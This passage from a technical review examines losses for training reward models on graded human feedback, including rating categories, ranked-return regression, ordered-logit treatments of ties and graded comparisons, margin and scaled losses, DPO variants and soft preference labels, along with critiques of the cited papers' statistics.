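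The third follow-up, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), combines classification with regression. A segment in category y, counting from 0, gets a target return of log(1 + α × the sum of y over its time steps), and a squared-error loss fits the predicted return to this target. With 50 time steps and the paper's α of 0.5, the targets for the lowest four categories are 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The gap between the first two targets is three quarters of the range across all four, which is a strong assumption about the spacing of the ratings.

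The combined loss adds the two parts as

L(c) / (2λ(c)²) + log λ(c) + L(r) / (2λ(r)²) + log λ(r),

where L(c) is the cross-entropy, L(r) is the squared error, and training also learns the two λ values. Setting the slope with respect to λ(c) to zero gives λ(c)² = L(c), and likewise for λ(r). Each part therefore gets a weight of 1 / (2 × its own loss), so the part that already fits better counts for more.

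The paper justifies the regression part by arguing that cross-entropy ignores the order of the categories. That is true of a softmax with free scores, but not of White and colleagues' formula, whose scores all depend on one return. In the ten-segment example, the loss for segment C is 5.24 with the label "ok" and would be 16.95 with "good".

With 2,000 ratings generated by a program, the combined method did better than the original on all six simulated robots over ten runs. It also beat PPO, a standard algorithm that trained on the true reward, but only when using the best of five category counts for each robot. Giving the method's two parts equal fixed weights worked almost as well in some settings.

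The follow-up studies found opposite trends on Quadruped. When Wu and colleagues reran the original method to compare it with RbRL 2.0, its score fell from 454 with three categories to 200 with six, in line with the first paper. When Rose and colleagues tested it with k = 1, its score rose from 149 with two categories to 478 with six. The best number of categories evidently depends on training settings as well as on the robot.

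### Ranking one clip from each category

Kharyal and colleagues dropped the boundaries. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning (R4), appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It draws one clip from every category, predicts each clip's return and ranks the clips by predicted return, starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its category number. If clips from categories 1, 2 and 0 get ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. R4 averages the loss over 64 such draws for each update.

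Ordinary ranks are useless for gradient training, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank as it was. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. For two clips, with the standard quadratic smoothing, the clip with the higher return gets a soft rank of

0.5 + gap / (2ε), up to a maximum of 1,

where the gap is the difference between the returns and ε sets the amount of smoothing. Once the gap reaches ε, the ranks are exact and the loss stops changing. If the order is right, this is what one wants. If it is wrong by more than ε, that pair gives the model no signal to correct it. Kharyal and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards, which should help to keep the gaps small enough to learn from.

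Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The ratings contain no errors, so every clip in a higher category has a higher true return than every clip in a lower one.
- The reward model is able to represent the true reward.
- The ranks are exact.

The theorem states that the loss is minimised by exactly those reward functions that correctly order every pair of clips from different categories. The solution set is "complete" because it includes all such functions and "minimal" because it includes no others. In the proof, if every pair is in order, any draw of one clip per category gets ranks equal to its category numbers, so the loss is zero. If some pair is out of order, a draw that contains it has a positive loss.

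The set of solutions includes the true reward and many others. Returns of 0 for "bad" clips and 1 for "good" ones satisfy the condition, and so do returns of 0 and 1,000. Clips within a category can also be in any order. A loss that counted misordered pairs would have the same solutions. R4 is therefore guaranteed only to keep the true reward among its solutions, and which solution it finds depends on the network and the penalty on large rewards.

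A second theorem allows soft ranks to differ from exact ranks by up to 0.39 when there are five categories. Two clips with nearly equal returns have soft ranks about 0.5 away from their exact ranks, so the theorem still doesn't cover near ties between categories.

### Whether the earlier loss squeezes returns

Kharyal and colleagues argue that White and colleagues' loss pulls the returns in each category towards a midpoint, which can exclude the true reward. This criticism is wrong for the two end categories, where the rating formula makes the loss pull returns towards 0 or 1.

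The returns still bunch together. If the rater had instead called segments A to E "bad", F to H "ok" and I and J "good", the predicted order of the ten segments would be perfect, and the total loss with k = 30 would be 0.83. Setting the returns of all the "bad" segments to 0, the "ok" ones to 0.5 and the "good" ones to 1 shifts the boundaries to 0.25 and 0.75. The loss falls to 0.05, although the model has lost every distinction within a category. A small k doesn't remove this incentive, as the loss still falls from 9.24 to 8.77 with k = 1. R4's loss is zero in both arrangements, provided the gaps between categories are large enough for exact ranks.

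The criticism is therefore right that returns bunch together, but wrong about where. A reward model has to give similar clips similar returns, so it can't bunch the returns within a category whose clips look very different. If raters disagree about similar clips, their conflicting labels also keep the returns apart. Bunching is most likely with a large network, few clips and perfectly consistent ratings.

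### How well R4 works

The cleanest comparison uses fixed datasets, because both methods then learn from the same clips and labels. A program rated clips of three simulated robots, and each method had five runs:

| Robot | Final score, R4 | Final score, White and colleagues' method | p-value, final score | p-value, whole learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
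| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

R4 did better on all three robots, though the evidence for each one is modest. The paper's text reports p < 0.03 for every robot, but the evidence for Reacher is weaker than that.

In a second set of experiments, the policy and the reward model learned together on six tasks. R4 beat White and colleagues' method by wide margins on four tasks, for example by 737 to 77 on the Walker robot's walking task. The two methods did not differ significantly on the two Quadruped tasks. On all six tasks, R4 also had higher average final scores than three methods that learn from comparisons.

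The significance tests for these final scores overstate the evidence. The published p-values fit about 50 observations per method rather than five, so the researchers probably counted several episodes from each run as independent. The tests on whole learning curves do fit five observations. In those tests, R4 beats all four rivals at the paper's significance threshold on one task, Humanoid-stand, although the researchers claim three tasks.

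These experiments varied more than the loss. R4's simulated rater began with as many as 17 categories, most at the low end where early clips fall, and later merged some. R4 also chose its clips differently. Some of its advantage here may come from the better-adapted scale, which could not explain its results on the fixed datasets.

To test how well the methods tolerate rating errors, the researchers moved a share of the pendulum ratings up or down by one category. R4 with 80% of the labels moved did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% moved.

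Human ratings gave similar results. In a user study, each participant gave 100 ratings per robot, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each set. On Reacher, the average final score was −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for the comparison method. On Hopper, the averages were 1,410 and 724. The p-values were about 0.005. The clips came from a fixed set, so nobody has yet shown that R4 works when people rate a policy that is still learning. Even so, the study is better evidence than a test with simulated raters, because the participants gave different ratings to clips with similar scores and used their categories very unevenly.

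### Error-free ratings or random draws

R4's theorem assumes that a clip fully determines its rating. No reward function can satisfy the theorem's condition if two identical clips receive different ratings, which is normal when ratings are random draws.

Kharyal and colleagues consider the case where a clip's label is random in an appendix. The squared error is then lowest when the clip's rank equals its expected rating, so R4 should still learn the right order whenever better clips have higher expected ratings. But this analysis leaves out the effect of drawing one clip from each category, which gives rare categories much more influence.

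For example, suppose a person has rated 1,000 clips, 700 as "bad", 250 as "ok" and 50 as "good". The clips include 100 reckless jumps, of which 60 were rated "bad" and 40 "good", and 100 cautious shuffles, all rated "ok". With the categories numbered 0, 1 and 2, the jumps average 0.8 and the shuffles 1.0, so the shuffles should rank higher. But R4's "good" clip is a jump 80% of the time, while its "bad" clip is a jump 9% of the time. When a training sample contains both a jump and a shuffle, the jump therefore usually has the higher rating, and R4 will tend to learn that order. ERL-VLM's balanced batches have the same effect. Drawing clips in proportion to how often each category occurs would avoid this, but R4 needs one clip from every category.

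Treating ratings as error-free is reasonable when a program assigns them, or when one careful person sorts clips into visibly distinct kinds, such as "fell at once", "stood briefly" and "hopped repeatedly". R4 suits such ratings, particularly if clips within a category differ in ways that matter. White and colleagues' boundary matching suits a single rater and a fixed, varied set of clips, where class sizes are stable and no category is empty. Neither method suits several raters with different standards, or qualities on which reasonable people disagree.

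An ordered logit on the segment's return would be a natural choice for those cases, since it treats labels as random draws. It also needs no rescaling of returns, so one extreme return cannot compress the others. None of these papers included it in their comparisons.

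## Graded comparisons as thresholds on a reward difference

An ordered logit can also describe graded comparisons if the difference between two rewards, d = r(A) − r(B), replaces the single reward. Thresholds then divide the range of d into intervals, so a small positive difference usually produces "A slightly better" and a large one "A much better". Statisticians have used this idea since the 1960s, but the best-known ways of training reward models on graded comparisons use only part of it.

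### Ties

The simplest graded comparison has three answers: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie no probability. In 1967 Rao and Kupper suggested that judges call a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive. Their model adds a number λ, at least 1, that makes winning harder:

P(A wins) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + λ × strength(B)).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, rewrite the model in terms of rewards. With each strength as exp(r), dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

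P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + λ exp(−d)) = σ(d − log λ).

By the same steps, P(B wins) = σ(−d − log λ). A tie has the remaining probability:

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − log λ) − σ(−d − log λ) = σ(log λ − d) − σ(−log λ − d).

This is the ordered logit's formula for a middle category with thresholds at −log λ and log λ, so the Rao-Kupper model is an ordered logit with three categories.

Davidson's model of 1970 is the softmax counterpart. He wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to stay equal to the ratio of their strengths, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. These requirements lead to

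P(A wins) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B) + 2ν√(strength(A) × strength(B))),

where ν controls how common ties are. The three outcomes have softmax scores of d/2 for A, −d/2 for B and log 2ν for a tie. The log odds of a win for A against a tie are d/2 − log 2ν, and those of a tie against a win for B are d/2 + log 2ν, so this is an adjacent-category model with equal slopes.

Chen and colleagues set λ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time in both models:

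| Reward difference | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Discarding ties loses data under Davidson's model but doesn't distort the rewards, because the decided comparisons still follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties exaggerates the reward differences. At a true difference of 2, A wins about 16 times as often as B, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the decided comparisons would estimate a difference of 2.8. Discarding weak preferences has the same effect in an ordered logit with more grades.

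### Seven grades

A scale with three grades in each direction and a tie has seven categories and needs six thresholds. With thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, the ordered logit gives:

| Label | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B better | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B slightly better | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| About the same | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
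| A slightly better | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A better | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| A much better | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Each label pushes the reward difference d by the probability of a lower label minus the probability of a higher one, as with single ratings. A positive push raises r(A) and lowers r(B) by the same amount, and a negative push does the reverse. The label "about the same" can therefore move the two rewards closer together, which a plain Bradley-Terry loss never does.

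The model assumes that the direction and grade of a preference reflect the same underlying reward difference. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, provides some evidence for this. Annotators chose the better of two responses and graded how strongly they preferred it. A reward model trained only on the direction of preference picked the response annotators preferred in 79.1% of test pairs with the strongest grade, 66.9% and 59.8% with the next two, and 54.5% with the weakest. The grades thus roughly match the differences that the reward model learned without being trained on the grades.

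Annotation instructions partly determine where one grade ends and the next begins. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "much better" if only one response was correct, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting. They also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. A "slightly better" label can therefore reflect a difference in length alone.

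If swapping the two responses only reverses the label, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. Let t be the lower threshold of "A slightly better" and t′ the upper threshold of "B slightly better". At a reward difference of d, the probability that A is rated at least slightly better is σ(d − t). After the swap, the difference is −d and the same judgement favours B, with probability σ(t′ + d). The two probabilities must be equal at every d, so t′ = −t. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this symmetry for all grades, so only half the thresholds need to be learned.

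They also test a version with unrestricted thresholds, arguing that people may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. But strongly preferring A to B is the same judgement as strongly rejecting B in favour of A. Its sign in the data depends only on which response comes first, so asymmetric thresholds can represent only an effect of position.

Position effects look small in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second response also received the higher helpfulness rating more often (39.3% versus 33.9%), so it may have been better more often. If position matters, adding one constant to d would correct a general preference for the second response without three extra thresholds.

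### The margin loss

Llama 2 used the grades by adding a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss. With d now meaning the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one,

loss = −log σ(d − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the larger set was 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the smaller was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

In an ordered logit with reward difference d, the probability of a label above a threshold m is 1 − σ(m − d), which equals σ(d − m). The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), is therefore the negative log-likelihood that the preference is at least as strong as the given grade, where the margin m is the grade's lower threshold. The loss does not use the grade's upper threshold.

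Suppose a pair has a reward difference of 4 and the label "slightly better", which covers the interval from 1 to 2. The ordered logit pushes the difference down by 0.83, because a difference of 4 predicts a stronger label, whereas the margin loss pushes it up by 0.05. Even if every rater chose "slightly better" for this pair, the margin loss would keep raising the difference forever, just as it would for "significantly better".

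The events "at least slightly better" and "at least better" overlap, so their probabilities don't add up to 1 across the grades. With the larger margins and a reward difference of 2, the probabilities of Meta's eight possible labels (four in each direction) add up to 2.57. The overlap also means that training can't learn the margins, because lowering a margin always lowers the loss. Developers have to choose them by hand.

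Margins also spread the rewards out. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 10% prefer B, all with the same grade. The best-fitting reward difference is 2.20 with no margin, 3.10 with a margin of 1 and 5.08 with a margin of 3. Meta found that margins pushed reward scores towards two extremes, more so with the set of larger margins, and warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

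The gain in accuracy was small:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Smaller | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Larger | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 annotation batches, covering both helpfulness and safety, so this helpfulness test had at most 14,000 pairs and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those standard errors imply, but a half-point difference is still weak evidence.

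Later results were mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin improved reward models when applied to all the data, but helped little when applied only to strong preferences, where the differences were already large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. According to Lambert, most developers still reduce grades to a chosen and a rejected response.

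### The scaled loss

Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log σ(d), with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

Multiplying the loss on each "much better" pair by a weight of m = 3 has the same effect as including that pair three times in the training data. Unlike a margin, the weight does not require a larger reward difference for a stronger grade. If 90% of raters prefer A and everyone chooses the same grade, the best-fitting difference is 2.20 whatever that grade is, because m multiplies every term. The grade affects the fit only when the model has to compromise between labels with different grades.

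Suppose one rater calls A "much better" and two call B "slightly better". The scaled loss counts the first rating three times and the other two once each, so the model learns that A wins 60% of the time, although only a third of the raters chose it. The prediction now estimates A's share of the ratings weighted by strength, rather than how often people prefer A. The weights 1, 2 and 3 also reintroduce the assumption that the grades are equally spaced.

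On RewardBench, the scaled loss did better than the alternatives from both starting points that Wang and colleagues tried:

| Starting model | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

These leads of 0.7 to 1.2 points are suggestive, but each score has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which favours whichever method had a version that scored unusually well by chance. The margins were 1, 2 and 3, and smaller ones might have done better.

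### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the thresholds together with the rewards. Their first loss is the negative log-likelihood of the ordered logit on d. For a grade with lower threshold l and upper threshold u, it is

−log(σ(u − d) − σ(l − d)).

The second is the all-threshold loss (Rennie and Srebro, 2005), which has one term for each threshold t that pushes d to the correct side of it. The term is −log σ(d − t) if the label lies above t and −log σ(t − d) if it lies below. On the seven-grade scale above, the terms for "A slightly better" push d above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 1.5 and 3. The margin loss keeps only the term for 0.5.

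The all-threshold loss is closely related to the ordered logit, although the paper presents it as an approach without a probability model. Each term is the correct negative log-likelihood for one yes-or-no question, such as whether the label is above "about the same". If the labels follow an ordered logit, every term is lowest on average at the true rewards and thresholds. However, the loss overstates the evidence because it counts a single label as six independent answers.

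The all-threshold loss is more sensitive to mistaken labels than the likelihood is. Adding up the loss's slopes shows that each label pushes the reward difference d by the label's number minus its expected number, as in Andrich's rating scale model. If A is far better, a mistaken "B much better" label pushes d down by almost 6 under the all-threshold loss, but by at most 1 under the likelihood.

The printed all-threshold formula misplaces labels that favour the first response. It gives "slightly better" the same interval as a tie and puts "much better" below the outermost threshold. The likelihood formula in the same paper has the right intervals, so this is probably an indexing error. If the researchers' code had the same error, their results would understate how well the loss works.

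### Growth without limit

Both losses can push the rewards and thresholds to infinity, for the same reason as with single ratings. If some solution puts every training pair's difference strictly between the two thresholds for its label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a number c changes the probability of each label to

σ(c(u − d)) − σ(c(l − d)).

Since u − d is positive and l − d is negative, this probability rises towards 1 as c grows, and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Each term in the all-threshold loss is −log σ(c × a positive number), which also approaches zero.

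The proof applies only to data that the model can fit perfectly. The loss on a pair on the wrong side of a threshold grows in proportion to c and eventually outweighs the gains on other pairs. If two raters give the same pair different labels, the model cannot fit both. But most datasets contain one final label per pair, and a large network may fit nearly all of these labels. In Afsharrad and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

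They state that their penalty on the sum of squared thresholds guarantees a finite solution and anchors the rewards. The second claim holds only for the middle grades. A "slightly better" label has thresholds on both sides, so bounded thresholds keep its best-fitting reward difference, d, bounded. "Much better", like the top category of a rating scale, has only a lower threshold, l, so its loss, −log σ(d − l), keeps falling as d rises.

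The guarantee fails for a dataset with a single pair labelled "much better", because increasing the reward difference always lowers the loss and leaves the penalty unchanged. The same problem arises in a real dataset if the network can increase the differences for the "much better" pairs without changing those for the other pairs.

The average rewards levelled off in the runs with a penalty, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because d can keep growing very slowly. Once d is well above the outer threshold, the gradient pushing it up is about exp(l − d). If training acted directly on d at a constant rate, ten times as many steps would raise it by only about 2.3, and sharing parameters between pairs slows it further. Developers who want a finite optimum should also put a small penalty on the rewards themselves.

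The threshold penalty also affects the unit of reward. The paper's algorithm adds the full penalty to the loss of every batch. If that loss is an average over pairs, as is usual, thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 with a penalty weight of 1 add 23 to it, while guessing all seven grades with equal probability gives a loss of only 1.95 before the penalty. Training then has to shrink the thresholds considerably, and the reward differences for the middle grades shrink with them. A policy trained with the same KL coefficient would stay closer to its starting model just because of the penalty weight, which the researchers varied between models and datasets.

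### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared their methods with the margin loss, the scaled loss and a soft-label loss. The soft-label loss assigns each grade a preference probability, as the method of Liu and colleagues does. The table gives the overall percentages on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style.

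| Benchmark and training data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Likelihood, symmetric | Likelihood, asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
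| | Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
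| | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Mean of the 12 scores | | 69.1 | 69.4 | 66.8 | **71.1** | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The symmetric likelihood method is the best single choice in this comparison, with the highest score in 7 of the 12 settings and the highest mean, 1.7 points above the scaled loss. But each method's 12 scores come from only six training runs, each with one random seed, so the table can't show how much the scores would vary across repeated runs.

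The paper's tests with altered labels suggest that the RewardBench score could change by several points. The score was 84.3 with the original labels, and shifting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them by one grade gave 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6. Much of this variation is probably chance, since shifting all the labels gave the highest score.

The asymmetric results also cast doubt on the explanation, since both versions should have benefited if learned thresholds were the main source of the improvement. The asymmetric version can represent every solution of the symmetric one and has only three more parameters. If the true thresholds are symmetric, it should learn nearly symmetric thresholds and similar rewards from thousands of pairs. Instead, its mean is 3.5 points lower than the symmetric version's and is also below those of the margin and scaled losses. The researchers take the gap as support for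 symmetry in human preferences, but training difficulties or chance are more likely causes.

Differences in the usable data may also matter. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs after removing those whose average grade rounded to zero. Afsharrad and colleagues report 8,677 training pairs, almost exactly the total with those pairs included. The ordered methods can learn from the zero-grade pairs, whereas a scaled loss would naturally give them a weight of zero. It is unclear how Afsharrad and colleagues handled these pairs in the other methods.

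HelpSteer2 annotators had to pick a winner, so a zero label is not a tie that anyone chose. It can arise when two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. An ordered logit fitted to these labels therefore models a rounded average of several people's answers, and its middle interval partly measures disagreement between them.

The main tables leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show whether using the grades helped. The paper compares that loss with the symmetric version only in a separate test of error size. A more convincing experiment would include it in the main comparison, give every method the same pairs and repeat each run with several seeds.

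### Earlier ordered models

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their work as the "first principled mathematical framework" for graded preferences in reward modelling. This is true only if it refers to training neural reward models on graded comparisons. They also wrongly state that nobody had previously applied ordinal regression to preference learning.

Gerhard Tutz extended the Bradley-Terry model to ordered responses in 1986, using cumulative probabilities of the difference between two items' strengths. With logistic noise and symmetric thresholds, this is the probability model behind the symmetric likelihood loss. Alan Agresti's 1992 paper on ordinal paired comparisons covers the cumulative and adjacent-category versions. These models give each item its own strength parameter. A reward model computes the strength from the text instead, but relates the difference in strengths to the label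 in the same way.

Researchers had also used graded comparisons in reward learning before Afsharrad and colleagues did. In 2021, Nils Wilde and colleagues introduced scale feedback for robots, in which a person moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one of two trajectories. Their method includes a probabilistic model of how the reward difference affects the slider's position. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to train language models. Afsharrad and colleagues cite none of this work.

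Its specific contribution is to train neural reward models and six thresholds together on human grades of language-model responses, and to compare the result with the losses developers were using. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) has since used the same construction in decision analysis. A person shows how strongly they prefer one level to another by placing blank cards between them. Learned thresholds with logistic noise turn the preference strength into a number of cards, and a minimum gap keeps any two thresholds from merging.

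### Training a policy without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It treats

β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

as the response's reward, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The constant cancels in d, so any model of labels that depends only on the reward difference can train a policy in this way.

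Chen and colleagues tested this with ties, on translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Performance fell when they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one response had won, but not when they used the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses, which treated these pairs as ties. Including ties also kept the policy closer to its starting model.

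That result supports modelling ties instead of discarding them, but software created all the ties. For summaries, the ties were pairs to which an earlier DPO model gave nearly equal rewards. Human ties may also include pairs that a rater found hard to judge or didn't read carefully. The experiments fixed λ and ν in advance, so they don't show whether a policy can learn the thresholds.

Wang and colleagues turned the margin and scaled losses into DPO objectives and reported that the scaled version performed best, but the differences were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare responses, plain DPO scored 40.4, the margin version 41.1 and the scaled version 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

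Afsharrad and colleagues give formulas for a DPO version of their two losses but leave testing to future work. "Much better" would have no upper limit in that version either. The loss on a pair with that rating keeps falling as the policy makes the rejected response less probable, and a penalty on the thresholds does not prevent this.

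## Graded comparisons as estimates of a preference probability

In a threshold model, "slightly better" stands for an interval of reward differences. It can also stand for a probability, since a rater who calls response A slightly better may be estimating that, say, 75% of people would prefer it. This reading needs no thresholds, because the Bradley-Terry model already links the probability that A is preferred to the reward difference d = r(A) − r(B).

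### The soft-label loss

A soft label p is a training target between 0 and 1 that replaces a yes-or-no preference. The loss is the cross-entropy between p and the Bradley-Terry prediction:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

A label of 0.75 has the same effect as giving three quarters of a vote to A and one quarter to B. When two clips tied, Christiano and colleagues gave each half a vote, which is a soft label of 0.5.

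Differentiating the loss shows that a label pushes d by p − σ(d). The push disappears when the predicted probability equals p, at d = log(p / (1 − p)), so every label strictly between 0 and 1 has a finite best reward difference. Afsharrad and colleagues credit this treatment of grades to Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, and give these values as an example:

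| Grade | Soft label | Best-fitting reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), again used a preference loss, with grades for single responses as an additional constraint on the reward model.

Soft labels correct a fault of the margin loss, which keeps raising the reward difference no matter how weak the grade is. If the difference is already 4 and the label is "slightly better", the soft-label loss pushes it down by 0.23.

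Afsharrad and colleagues object that the values are arbitrary. The labels in the table are evenly spaced, but the top step in reward difference is two and a half times as large as the bottom one. Changing the top label from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise its reward difference from 2.94 to 4.60. Few developers could say which difference better describes "significantly better", yet the choice affects how strongly later training pushes a policy toward the best responses.

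A developer could instead measure the probability by collecting several votes on each comparison. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of raters who chose A. A precise estimate is expensive because it requires many raters. With four raters and a true share of 0.75, the standard error is 0.22. Graded labels are appealing because one rater's choice of words might provide some of the information that would otherwise require many votes.

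### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues give conditions under which one rater's grade can replace those votes. They assign each grade a number between 0 and 1 and assume that these numbers are unbiased, meaning that for any pair of responses, the average number over raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. One rater's number can be far from that share as long as the errors cancel across raters. They defend the assumption with the "wisdom of the crowd", the observation that the average of many people's estimates is often close to the truth.

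Binary labels are a special case. If 80% of people prefer A and each rater reports 1 if she prefers A and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.8.

For scales with more levels, Liu and colleagues construct label probabilities that meet the condition. The label is always one of the two available values on either side of the true share, and the probabilities make the average come out right. Suppose the true share is 0.8 and the scale has three values, 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". The label is then "same" with probability 0.4 and "better" with probability 0.6, because

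0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

The experiments use a five-level scale with values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. On this scale, a pair with a true share of 0.8 would always get "slightly better". A pair with a true share of 0.88 would get "slightly better" 60% of the time and "better" 40% of the time.

Cross-entropy suits such labels because it is linear in the label. Since log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, the loss for a label z simplifies to

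loss = log(1 + exp(d)) − z × d.

If z varies between raters but has mean p, the average loss is log(1 + exp(d)) − p × d, which depends on the labels only through their mean. Binary, three-level and five-level labels with this mean therefore have the same expected loss at every reward difference, and with unlimited data they all lead to the same reward function. Squared error on the predicted probability would have the same best prediction, but its average would also include the variance of the labels.

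The linearity also means that conflicting grades are averaged. If one rater calls A "significantly better" (0.95) and two call B "slightly better" (0.25 each), the mean label is 0.48, so the model learns that B is very slightly ahead. With weights of 3 and 1 for the same two grades, the scaled loss puts A's chance of winning at 60%.

### Why finer labels reduce overfitting

With limited data, the labels' variance does matter. Under the two-value construction, a label between neighbouring values a and b has variance (p − a)(b − p):

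| True share preferring A | Variance, binary labels | Variance, three levels | Variance, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

When the true share is 0.8, about 2.7 binary labels estimate it as precisely as one three-level label.

Liu and colleagues formalise this advantage in a theorem about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit noise. Each training pair gets a sign of +1 or −1 from a fair coin toss, and a model's loss on that pair is multiplied by the sign. The complexity is the expected value of the largest average signed loss that any model in the family can achieve. A flexible family can match its losses to almost any pattern of signs, so its complexity is high. By a standard bound, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the training loss, plus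 twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

Finer labels lower the complexity because a coarse label is a fine label with extra noise. A developer who has a five-level label of 0.8 can produce a valid binary label by tossing a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.8. The loss for the fine label equals the average loss over the coarse labels, again because the loss is linear. The best match to the averaged pattern cannot have a higher value than the average value of the best matches to each noisy pattern, so the complexity with fine labels is never higher than with coarse ones.

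When all the responses in a dataset are equally good, binary labelling makes the winner of each pair random. A large network can memorise these winners, although they are useless for predicting preferences between new pairs. If every pair is labelled "same" instead, there are no random winners to memorise.

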